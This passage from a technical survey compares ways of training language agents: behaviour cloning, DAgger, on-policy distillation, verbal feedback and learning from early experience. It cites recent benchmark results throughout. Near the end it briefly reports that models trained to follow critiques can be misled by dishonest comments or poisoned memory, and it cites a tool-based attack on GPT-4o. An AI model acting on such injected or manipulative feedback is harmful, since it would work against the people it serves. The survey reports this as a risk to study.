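That limit applies to every method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those used in online imitation learning. DAgger's corrections change which situations the learner trains on, but they don't give a small model the capacity to reproduce its demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues found a method that avoids the growth in principle, but it requires an impractical amount of computation. They also showed that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do much better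 for a simplified class of language models.

Interaction can still help a learner that can't copy the expert perfectly. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that such a learner must act in the environment to find out which mistakes do serious harm. For example, a refund agent might be unable to copy both a clerk's wit and the clerk's care with account numbers, and the clerk's records alone don't show that account numbers matter more.

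They also explain why practising from the demonstrator's situations can be useless. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point. It might bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch a person would use to insert it. The researchers therefore start some of the practice from situations in less skilled attempts, which the learner can reach itself. Similarly, an agent without a phone can't use the correction "phone the warehouse".

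*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises two theoretical results from 2026 that make a stronger case for interaction. Sriraman and colleagues consider a demonstrator whose actions are sometimes corrupted by noise. A learner that only studies records can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with task length to match the uncorrupted demonstrator's performance. If the learner can interact and the form of the corruption is known, the number grows only polynomially. Viano and colleagues show that an interactive learner can match its demonstrator even if it cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, provided it can represent how good each action is.

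The theory doesn't show that either cloning or interaction is better in general. Cloning has a good guarantee when the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, while interaction has proven advantages in several cases where the learner can't, or where the records are noisy.

### Better-placed labels or just more of them

DAgger gives the learner more labels as well as labels in different situations, so a fair test has to separate the two effects. A robotics study, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), did this for a robot that retrieves objects from a crowded space. The robot succeeded in 66.7% of 511 test scenes when it was trained on 26,373 labels collected while the demonstrator was in control. Its success rate rose to 87.8% when the same number of labels came from situations the learner had reached, with the same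 amount of training.

Training on more of the demonstrator's situations did not close the gap between ordinary cloning and DAgger. With 111,555 labels, ordinary cloning succeeded 78.8% of the time and DAgger 90.7%. The first round of corrections produced most of DAgger's gain, raising success to 87.1%. These averages over three training runs are strong evidence that which situations are labelled can matter more than how many. But this kind of robot policy doesn't start with a language model's general knowledge of how to recover from mistakes.

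Corrections don't help if the learner's main problem is something other than compounding errors. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) applied DAgger to two tasks on which a cloned model had 0% accuracy, tracking animals' behaviour and tracking their limbs. Researchers collected 50 attempts at each task, with the model in control 90% of the time and a program supplying the correct actions. Accuracy stayed at 0% on both. The paper concludes that the tasks were too difficult for the model and that compounding errors were not the cause. Fifty attempts is a small number, so more might have helped, but an agent that fails even in situations the demonstrator encountered has a problem other than covariate shift.

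In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a language agent that writes test programs for computer chips. A simulator runs each program and measures its coverage, meaning how much of the chip's design the program exercises. The agent can then revise the program. The demonstrator model had 30 billion weights and the learner had four billion.

The researchers kept the number of simulator runs and the size of the dataset fixed. Early in training, the learner improved more when the demonstrator revised the learner's drafts than when the demonstrator wrote both the drafts and the revisions. Once the learner was nearly as good as the demonstrator, its own revisions became competitive as training data. By the end of training, the learner passed 69.2% of the main test, while the demonstrator passed 63.9%.

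However, ordinary cloning had already taken the learner from 28.4% to 60.2%. The demonstrator's corrections then raised this to 67.0%, and the learner's own revisions added the last 2.2 points.

### Handing over partway through

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured covariate shift in agents that fix software bugs. Their learners, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, had been trained on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers recorded 50 attempts per model on ten randomly chosen problems. They then used another model to convert the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, to measure the distance between the learners' histories and Claude's.

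The distance between the learners and Claude, the demonstrator, fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. The distance between random subsets of Claude's attempts stayed very low, so the learners drifted away from Claude despite being trained to copy it. This measure can't be used to distinguish harmful drift from a different but equally good way of fixing the bug. The results of changing the training data are stronger evidence.

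The on-policy expert corrections method starts with the learner in control. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the demonstrator takes over and finishes the task. The software keeps the whole history but rewrites it in the demonstrator's usual format, without indicating that another model took the earlier steps. In one example, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The demonstrator then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

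The researchers keep only attempts whose final fix passes the tests. They train the learner on the demonstrator's steps and leave the learner's own steps out of the loss. The learner's steps remain in the context, so the learner trains on examples of recovering from the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

In DAgger, the demonstrator suggests an action at each step, but the learner often carries on acting, so it is hard to tell whether any one suggestion was good. If the demonstrator takes over instead, an automatic test can check the completed attempt. After the handover, however, the situations no longer result from the learner's own actions, so this method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

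The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The benchmark is no longer useful for ranking leading agents, but it can still help compare training methods that start from the same small model.

| Training data added to the 32-billion-weight learner | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 cloned trajectories | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 961 cloned trajectories | 39.0 |
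| 961 corrections and 2,000 cloned trajectories | 40.0 |

The model trained on the mixture of 961 corrections and 961 cloned trajectories solved 15 more of the 500 problems than the model trained on 3,000 cloned trajectories, with about a third less data. That difference could be due to chance. Compared with training on 2,000 cloned trajectories, a fairer match in size, the mixture led to 23 more solved problems. Early experiments suggested that the mixture worked better than either kind of data alone, so these results don't support replacing ordinary demonstrations with corrections.

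If covariate shift explains the gain, corrections that begin later should help more, because the learner has had more time to drift. Lauffer and colleagues divided their corrections into three equal sets by the turn at which the demonstrator took over. Training on the earliest set gave a score of 31.0%, on the middle set 32.4% and on the latest 32.6%. The scores rise in the predicted order, but the differences are too small to be good evidence for covariate shift.

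### The harm from copying the learner's own steps

Masking the learner's steps was essential for the larger model. When the researchers included those steps in the loss, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, close to its score before this training. Training it entirely on its own successful attempts also severely reduced its performance. The smaller model scored 17% on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, with or without the masking.

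An attempt that passes the tests can still contain steps that are not worth copying. Some problems were easy enough that an agent could get stuck in a loop and still solve them. A long loop contains many nearly identical actions, so training on it has a large effect on the weights. The researchers removed any attempt that repeated the same action three times in a row or used a file-reading command 20 or more times in a row. This filter removed 8.46% of the smaller model's data and 3.63% of the larger model's. Without it, the larger model scored 36.4% instead of 40.0%.

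The chip-testing agent, by contrast, benefited from training on its own revisions. Zhang and colleagues had selected revisions that produced the largest measured improvement in a poor draft, whereas the unmasked software trajectories included all the learner's wandering before the demonstrator stepped in. On-policy situations seem useful in both projects, but whether the learner should copy its own actions there depends on how carefully those actions were selected.

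### Judging every token the learner writes

On-policy distillation also trains the learner in its own situations, but the demonstrator scores the learner's actions instead of supplying replacements. The learner writes a response, and the demonstrator, which must be a language model, calculates its own probability of writing each token. Training then makes a token more likely if the demonstrator gave it a higher probability than the learner did, and less likely if the demonstrator gave it a lower one.

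Suppose the refund agent writes "approved" with probability 0.5. If the demonstrator gives that token a probability of 0.05, its score is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training pushes the probability down. If the demonstrator gives it 0.9, the score is about +0.59 and the probability goes up. The update resembles reinforcement learning, except that the demonstrator's judgement of each token takes the place of a reward. Over all the tokens the learner might write, the method minimises a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

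$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)}$$

Behaviour cloning corresponds to minimising the forward KL divergence, which penalises the learner for giving low probability to something the demonstrator does. Swapping the demonstrator's and learner's probabilities gives the reverse KL divergence, which penalises the learner for doing something the demonstrator would hardly ever do.

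This gives feedback on every token without anyone writing a correction, but it requires the demonstrator's token probabilities. Neither a clerk nor a commercial model that returns only text can provide these. Di and colleagues also cite evidence that valid answers can be penalised when the two models divide text into tokens differently. The self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues avoids both problems because one model plays both roles.

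### DAgger for language agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on software problems. The learners were Qwen3 models with four and eight billion weights, and the demonstrator was Qwen3-Coder, which has 30 billion. At each turn, the training software chose at random whether to carry out the learner's action or the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's share of the actions was high at first and shrank towards zero during training.

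Whichever model acted, the demonstrator also gave its own action for that situation, and the learner trained on that action with the ordinary cloning loss, so the method needs only the demonstrator's text. In on-policy distillation, a weak learner's first attempts go wrong so quickly that the demonstrator mostly judges situations that are already beyond recovery. Having the demonstrator act often in the early rounds also solves this problem.

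The researchers tested the agents on 466 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because the others would not run in their setup. They also tried a version, similar to Lauffer and colleagues' method, in which the learner starts and the demonstrator finishes.

| Training method | Four-billion-weight learner (%) | Eight-billion-weight learner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
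| Behaviour cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Learner starts, demonstrator finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger scored highest with both learners, beating behaviour cloning by 4.4 and 6.4 points. The smaller lead could be due to chance, but that is less likely because DAgger led with both models. On 100 further problems from the same source as the training tasks, DAgger scored 17% and cloning 15% with the smaller learner, and 19% and 12% with the larger one. The comparison with GRPO is less informative because GRPO used 293 training problems, while the other methods used 2,338.

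The table also supports using demonstrations. Cloning alone accounts for more than 70% of DAgger's improvement over the untrained model in both cases. Going by this experiment, a shop with good records but no clerk free to give corrections would still get most of the benefit.

Li and colleagues checked whether DAgger worked for the reason they proposed. They let the smaller learner attempt 100 problems and measured the reverse KL divergence between its predictions and the demonstrator's in the situations it reached. Under behaviour cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Cloning's success rate on a subset of the benchmark peaked at 20% and ended at 19%, while DAgger's rose to 26%. The divergence is more direct evidence of covariate shift than the distance between histories, because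 it compares what the two models would do in the same situation.

### How closely the data must follow the learner

Collecting new attempts after every change to the learner's weights would take a lot of compute, and several recent experiments suggest that this is often unnecessary. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) tested a version that collects attempts from the original learner once and reuses them throughout training. This version was more accurate than full on-policy distillation for 14 pairs of demonstrator and learner, by up to 13.6 points, and made training up to 11.4 times faster.

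The paper's explanation is that the demonstrator also faces covariate shift. When the two models are poorly matched, training can lead the learner to write text that the demonstrator is less and less likely to produce, which makes the demonstrator's judgements less useful. *ADWIN* (2026) found a similar problem within single responses. As the learner's text got longer, the demonstrator's predictions became more spread out, and more of the learner's tokens fell outside the demonstrator's preferred choices. A human expert may have the same difficulty. For example, a clerk who has never paid a refund twice may not know the best way to undo the mistake.

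*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested the effects of data source and KL divergence direction separately, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on scientific, medical and arithmetic problems. Forward KL worked well whether the learner or the demonstrator had written the training text. Reverse KL was much more sensitive to the source and worked better with the learner's own (on-policy) text. Some of the apparent advantage of on-policy data may therefore depend on the loss used with it. On-policy data still helped with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle under both losses, although the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

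These were reasoning problems in which the model writes an answer without changing anything outside its own text. An agent that edits files or issues payments also changes its environment, so it has more ways to reach situations the demonstrator's records don't cover. The results are a good reason to doubt that every training run needs fresh attempts, but weaker evidence about long tasks with tools.

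### A demonstrator on call

A shop can record its clerks once, but it needs them back each time the agent's attempts are corrected. If the agent makes 200 attempts of eight steps each per round, labelling every step takes 1,600 decisions. At 30 seconds per decision, three rounds take 40 hours. That estimate may be too low, because the clerk has to read an unfamiliar history before each decision.

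*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes several ways to reduce this work. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help only when the situation is new or it seems likely to fail. The method detects new situations by training several policies and checking whether they disagree. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it struggles, which reduces the labelling needed but still requires someone's attention. A refund agent could request help as in ThriftyDAgger, but it would not do so if it were confidently wrong about a purchase date.

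When the demonstrator is a model, corrections mainly require computation, because Li and colleagues' method queries the model for an action in every situation the learner reaches. Each attempt also needs a working environment, and Zhang and colleagues note that one run of an industrial chip simulator can take minutes or hours. A shop's environment includes customers, who shouldn't have to deal with an early agent's mistakes so that it can learn from them. The shop would need simulated customers or a clerk who approves each action before it takes effect.

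The results with reused attempts and the large gain from the robot's first round of corrections suggest that a single round may provide much of the benefit. But the retrained learner can make new mistakes, and corrections collected for an earlier version gradually become off-policy as the learner changes.

Corrections are also ambiguous in the same way as demonstrations. A label such as "ask the customer for a receipt" doesn't give the reason for asking. The clerk could often explain why in one sentence, but DAgger records only the action.

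## Teaching by verbal feedback

A comment in ordinary language can supply the reason that a corrected action leaves out. Suppose the refund agent pays $30 for an undamaged mug. The agent can learn from a score of 0 that the attempt failed, but not which step was wrong. A correction ("refuse") shows what the clerk would have done, but the clerk might have refused because the mug was undamaged or because the customer had made an earlier claim. The clerk could write, "The mug wasn't damaged. We refund damaged goods at any price, and nothing else."

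In the earlier example with five yes-or-no facts, each correction gives the right decision for only one of the 32 kinds of request. There are 2³² possible rules for paying or refusing them, so a learner that starts with no preference among the rules needs 32 corrections to find the right one. The clerk's comment gives the right decision for all 32 kinds. The agent can apply the comment because it learned in pretraining what "damaged" and "at any price" mean, so the method depends on a model that already understands the language.

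Comments can also include things that the record omits, such as a phone call to the warehouse. The person commenting doesn't have to know the right action. A clerk who has never reversed a double payment can still point out that the agent paid twice.

### Where the comment goes

The shop could save the clerk's comment and put it in the agent's prompt for later requests. It could use the comment to prepare data for imitation, by removing the bad payment or having the agent redo the attempt. Or it could update the agent's weights based on how the comment changes the agent's predictions.

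Uses of verbal feedback differ in how long the effect lasts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and classifies methods by when language takes effect. A comment in the prompt affects the current attempt, or later ones if the software stores it. A comment used in training can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Some training methods use the comment's full text, while others reduce it to a score for each step or a preference between two answers.

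### Reflexion and the written memory

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had agents write comments on their own failures and keep them in the prompt. The weights never change. The method works as follows:

1. The actor, a language model with instructions and a few examples, attempts the task.
2. The evaluator judges the attempt. It can be a fixed rule, a set of tests or another prompted model.
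3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory and the verdict, then writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next.
4. The software adds the reflection to a memory that holds at most three.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the memory in its prompt.

In one household task, the agent had to use a desk lamp to examine a mug. It picked up the mug from a desk that also held a lamp, then left and failed to use a lamp elsewhere. In its reflection, the agent noted where the first lamp was and planned to go there first, and it succeeded on the second attempt.

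Shinn and colleagues tested the method on 134 ALFWorld chores. Their evaluator triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of retries, the agent completed 130 chores. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points behind.

A test on 100 questions about Wikipedia articles better isolates the effect of the written reflection. The agent received the relevant text, and its accuracy rose eight points more when it saw both the record of its last attempt and a reflection than when it saw the record alone. On HumanEval, a Python programming benchmark, GPT-4 raised its score from 80% to 91% by writing its own tests and reflecting on the failures.

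These results are historically important, but they mostly measure retries of the same task. The lamp was in the same place on the second attempt, but the next refund customer will have a different order. In the Wikipedia test, the evaluator also checked each answer against the correct one, which a deployed agent doesn't have.

### Choosing which actions to imitate

In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) used feedback to select training data. They began with a small policy trained by behaviour cloning and let it act. GPT-4 then read text records of these attempts, up to 20 steps at a time, judged whether the agent was on the right track and listed the helpful steps. They trained a small feedback model to reproduce these judgements.

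From then on, the policy acted and the feedback model judged each step. The policy trained with the ordinary cloning loss on the original demonstrations and the steps judged helpful. For comparison, the researchers used GPT-4 as a demonstrator that supplied the next action, with the same budget of 100,000 output tokens.

| Training | ALFWorld chores (%) | ScienceWorld experiments (%) | Touchdown street directions (%) |
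|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Cloning and GPT-4's actions | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Cloning and actions chosen by feedback | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same method, with one round of practice in the test environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |

Feedback added only one or two points to cloning. The larger gains in the last row needed no new demonstrations or calls to GPT-4, but the comparison isn't fair because the cloned policy had no practice in the test environments.

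Copying GPT-4's actions made the policy worse on two of the three tests, while using GPT-4 as a critic improved all three. GPT-4 completed only 3% of the ALFWorld chores by itself, so a model can be a useful critic even if it would be a poor demonstrator. DAgger cannot learn from such a critic, because it must be given the right action.

But the policy never learned from an explanation, because the feedback model passed on only a yes or no for each step. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version that gave reasons, which matched GPT-4's verdicts about as well as the original, but they intended the reasons for people checking the data. Their results are stronger evidence for judging individual steps than for explaining the judgements.

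### Learning from the second attempt

An agent can learn to use critiques well without getting better at working alone. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered a question, read a critique from a much larger model and answered again. After GRPO training on both answers, its first answers to logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars were right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% after GRPO without critiques.

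Song and colleagues proposed two ways to improve the first answer. One is a form of self-distillation, in which the model's revised answer becomes a training target for the original request. If *x* is the request, *y*₁ the revised answer and *R* the reward, the update follows this direction:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R(y_1)-\bar R_0\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\right]$$

Here *R̄*₀ is the average reward of the model's first answers to the same request. The probability on the right is that of the model giving the revised answer without seeing the critique, as it will have to do later.

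Suppose a quarter of the first answers are right. A correct revision then gets a weight of 0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25. If good critiques make every revision correct, each still gets 0.75. GRPO's usual comparison would give each one zero, because no revision did better than the others. If the weights were 1 for a correct revision and 0 for an incorrect one, the method would amount to cloning the successful revisions. Song and colleagues also tried that, and it did worse.

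Their other method uses reinforcement learning and also trains the model to predict the critique from the request and its own answer. The table gives results for first answers, with no critique available.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller puzzles (%) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest-path puzzles (%) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
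| MATH500 problems (%) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Story writing (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large for puzzles, where the test closely resembles the training, and much smaller for mathematics. Feedback Descent, which improves text without changing the model's weights, scored 5.5% on the truth-teller puzzles but 8.25 on story writing, so changing the weights mattered far more for the puzzles.

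To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a sentence saying only whether the model's answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both the puzzles and the mathematics. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can learn more from comments than from a score. However, the critic had 235 billion weights and the learner eight billion, so some of the benefit may come from the critic's greater ability. The baselines don't include training on the critic's own solutions.

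### When the model that read the comment is the teacher

Self-distillation can also work without a second attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) presents SDPO, in which the model recomputes the probability of each token in its first attempt with the feedback in its prompt. Training compares these probabilities with those the model assigned before receiving the feedback.

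In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes one, and the user comments, "Don't include n." With this comment in its prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the part of its code that sets the end of the range, while its other predictions barely change. The loss is:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\right)$$

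The feedback is *f*, and *y*₍<t₎ is the part of the attempt before token *t*. The teacher is the same model with *f* in its prompt. Each update treats the teacher's predictions as a fixed target, so the loss doesn't pull the teacher towards the student, but the teacher still changes during training because its weights follow the student's. Shenfeld and colleagues' method is similar but uses a demonstration instead of SDPO's feedback. If a clerk's comment lowers the refund agent's probability of writing "approved" from 0.5 to 0.05, the score for that token is −2.3, as in the earlier example of on-policy distillation. Here both probabilities come from the agent, so the clerk only has to write the comment.

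Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, along with one of the model's own successful attempts if it had any. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. In a separate comparison of feedback types, the messages were most useful alongside a successful attempt. Accuracy was 48.3% with both, 42.6% with only the attempt and 39.9% with only the messages.

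The researchers also applied SDPO to single problems that the model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward can't improve the model until the first success, but SDPO can learn from the error message after every failure. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the prompt. The prompt has limited room, so the software had to discard the oldest feedback, whereas SDPO avoids that limit by changing the model's weights.

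### New problems undo the coding gains

A serious weakness of the main LiveCodeBench result is that SDPO was tested on the same problems it was trained on, although half of each problem's test cases were hidden during training. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) pointed this out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* and repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. The table shows the change in accuracy on the new problems after 200 training steps, averaged over four runs.

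| Model | GRPO (points) | SDPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO still gained 17 to 18 points on the hidden test cases for the problems used in training. It had learned to solve those problems without getting better at programming in general. This objection doesn't affect the experiment on single hard problems, where the only aim was to solve the given problem. It also doesn't apply directly to Song and colleagues' methods, which use a reward as well as text and were trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another.

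The cause may be that the teacher has information the student lacks. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the self-teacher was given the reference solution to each problem. The trained model began to mention a "reference solution" that it hadn't been given, and its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps, then fell. *DemoPSD* (2026) extends this explanation to SDPO. The student can't fully match a teacher that has extra information, so once it has learned what it can, further training leads it to memorise the answer to each problem.

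A clerk's comments could have the same effect. The comment "This customer bought the mug two years ago" makes the agent more likely to refuse, but if the agent can't see purchase dates, it learns only to refuse requests that look like this one. The comment "Ask for the receipt before you decide" gives it a step it can take next time.

The form of the feedback matters too. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model on feedback that followed its own reasoning. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, the critic copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones in the model's style. This beat GRPO by 16.11 points and self-distillation from a reference solution by 5.27. Kara and Ersoy attribute the gain to the fact that a different solution pushes the model to change every step, including the correct ones. But the critic's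 rewrites supply corrections as well as comments, so the result also supports the case for correcting the learner's own attempts.

Long tasks add more difficulties. Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, used successful attempts as feedback for a small search agent. The self-teacher answered questions better than the student, but the student didn't keep improving and fell into stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question. When the teacher's weights changed more slowly than the student's, the student got worse at first but eventually improved.

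### Lessons from failed tool calls

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) report some of the best recent results for agents trained with verbal feedback. They built 557 simulated services based on real tools. To make the services fail realistically, they logged 177,700 tool results from other benchmarks, found 24,510 errors among them, and added the same kinds of errors to the services. Nine models then attempted tasks in these services. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 lessons, each describing a recurring mistake and a remedy.

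The lessons produced three kinds of training record. In the first, the software rewound a failed attempt to just before its first mistake and added the relevant lesson to the prompt, and the learner continued from there. In the second, the learner restarted the whole task with the lesson. In the third, a simulated user gave the lesson as a correction partway through the task. The researchers kept only the records in which the learner completed the task. They deleted the lessons from these records but left in the user's corrections, since real users also send such messages.

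The learner trained with the cloning loss on these records and on its own ordinary successes. Lauffer and colleagues' method also starts from the learner's mistakes, but it has a stronger model take over instead of letting the learner finish the task itself with advice. Dong and colleagues then used reinforcement learning in services with occasional errors. They added a term that compares each token's probability with and without a lesson in the prompt, much as SDPO does.

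All the methods in the table start from Qwen3-8B. Agent-World trains agents in many simulated services but doesn't use written lessons. VitaBench covers deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings.

| Method | τ²-Bench average (%) | τ²-Bench retail (%) | VitaBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 26.2 | 34.0 | 11.4 |
| Reflexion | 34.5 | 43.0 | 6.8 |
| Agent-World | 54.6 | 72.8 | 14.5 |
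| Agent-Reflex | 62.1 | 68.4 | 17.5 |

Agent-Reflex had the best average, but Agent-World did better on the retail tasks, which are closest to the work of a refund desk. A shop might therefore gain as much from varied practice as from written lessons. Reflexion raised scores on one benchmark and lowered them on the other.

Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the agent on a version of τ²-Bench with faulty tools and difficult users. The full method scored 45.9%, against 20.2% for the original model. The score fell to 43.0% without the records of user corrections and to 41.3% without the records that continue from a mistake. Both kinds of record helped, but neither accounts for most of the improvement. In a separate test of the last stage alone, training with lessons beat reinforcement learning with the same tool errors but no lessons. This is better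 evidence that the lessons contributed.

### Critics that are wrong

An agent that writes its own feedback may repeat the misunderstanding that caused its mistake. Shinn and colleagues tested this on 50 hard programming problems in Rust by removing either the tests or the written reflection.

| Method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt by GPT-4 | 60 |
| Reflection without tests | 52 |
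| Tests without reflection | 60 |
| Tests and reflection | 68 |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, and it damaged correct programs by editing them. Tests alone didn't help, because the agent found errors but didn't fix them properly. Each difference is only four problems, but both fit the wider evidence. Tayal and colleagues cite several studies in which self-correction made answers worse when the critic had the same blind spots as the writer. If an error comes from missing knowledge, the model can't find that knowledge by criticising itself.

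Outside evidence helps only if it is reliable. On a second Python benchmark, MBPP, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% for a single attempt. Of the programs that passed tests the model wrote itself, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. An agent can also be misled by an accurate error message if it misidentifies the cause of the error.

Defenders of verbal feedback can reply that the critic can be trained. The survey cites evidence that separately trained critics do better than untrained self-critics. Song and colleagues trained a model to predict a stronger critic's comments, and it could then write its own comments and use them to revise its answers. Revising this way improved its results more than training its self-critiques by reward alone, although the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

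Comments from other people can also be wrong or dishonest. A customer may tell the refund agent that it should have paid, regardless of the shop's rules. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to follow critiques may follow incorrect ones, and that a bad comment stored in memory can mislead the agent long afterwards. They also cite an attack through an agent's tools that succeeded 96.7% of the time against GPT-4o.

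The best protection is to use comments to generate possible changes and a separate test to choose which ones to keep. Song and colleagues weight each revision by its reward, and Dong and colleagues discard records that fail an automatic check. This works for a payment but not for tact, so the shop has to trust the critic to judge tact, which is one of the qualities that made comments attractive.

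### Lessons that fit only one case

Suppose a customer who has already sent a photo tells a claims agent, "Stop asking me for photos." The agent should learn to check for an existing photo before asking. If it learns never to ask, it will pay fraudulent claims. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this problem as central to learning from users. One message may call for several changes that apply in different conditions, or it may not justify any lasting change.

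Stored reflections have the same problem. "Go to desk 1" is useful only in the room where the agent wrote it. More general lessons can also lower performance. In Dong and colleagues' tests, ExpeL, which stores insights drawn from many past attempts, raised the τ²-Bench average from 26.2% to 33.6% but lowered the score on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, from 54.0% to 44.0%.

Supporters can reply that a comment, unlike an example, can include the limits of its lesson. "Don't ask for a photo if the customer has already sent one" prevents the kind of overgeneralisation that led Google DeepMind's model to ask for clarification of 1+1. Dong and colleagues also reduced the risk by drawing the lessons for each service from at least five different tasks. But a person writing a comment may not foresee every exception, so the shop still needs to test the agent on cases where the lesson shouldn't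 apply.

### Who writes the comments

If a clerk spends two minutes reading and commenting on each of 200 attempts, a round of feedback takes nearly seven hours, which is most of a working day. Labelling every step of those attempts, at the earlier estimate of 30 seconds per decision, takes over 13 hours. Comments would then take less time than DAgger's corrections, although a careful explanation could easily take longer than two minutes.

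Models can learn from unsolicited comments, even when the user doesn't intend to train them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on users' follow-up messages, using the same comparison of probabilities as SDPO. In one example, a user who wanted a one-word answer replies, "I said YES or NO only." A refund desk would get plenty of such messages, but customers complain about correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

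The shop could also have clerks comment on a few hundred attempts and train a small feedback model to judge the rest, as Zhong and colleagues did with GPT-4's verdicts. It is unclear how well this would work with people. The feedback came from GPT-4 in that project and from a 235-billion-weight model in Song and colleagues' work, while Dong and colleagues simulated their users. These systems could produce detailed comments on thousands of attempts, but a busy clerk might write only "wrong, check the rules".

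## Learning from the results of the agent's own actions without a reward

Even if no clerk is free to write comments, a shop can let its agent find out what different actions do. The refund records show only what followed the clerk's actions, so an agent cloned from them never learns what its own mistakes lead to. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, where the environment responds to a failed action with "Nothing happens." A cloned agent failed to put a cloth in a cabinet, then repeated the same action for more than 30 steps until the attempt ended.

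Many environments don't return a reward. A website may accept a form without indicating whether each field was right, but it does return a new page, which may show an error message or a changed total. *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, first released by Zhang and colleagues in October 2025, uses these responses as training data. The paper defines "early experience" as the data an agent gathers by trying its own actions and recording what happens next, without a reward.

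### Trying what the demonstrator did not do

The method starts from ordinary demonstrations. At each demonstrated state *s*ᵢ, the model proposes several alternatives to the demonstrator's action *a*ᵢ. The software carries out each alternative, *a*ᵢʲ, from *s*ᵢ and records the next state, *s*ᵢʲ.

In an example from τ-bench's retail tasks, a customer gives her name and postcode, and the demonstrator looks her up with a tool called "find_user_id_by_name_zip". The model proposes "find_user_id_by_name_and_zip", which doesn't exist, and the environment returns "Unknown action".

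Zhang and colleagues use these records in two ways. In next-state prediction, which they call implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict how the environment will respond:

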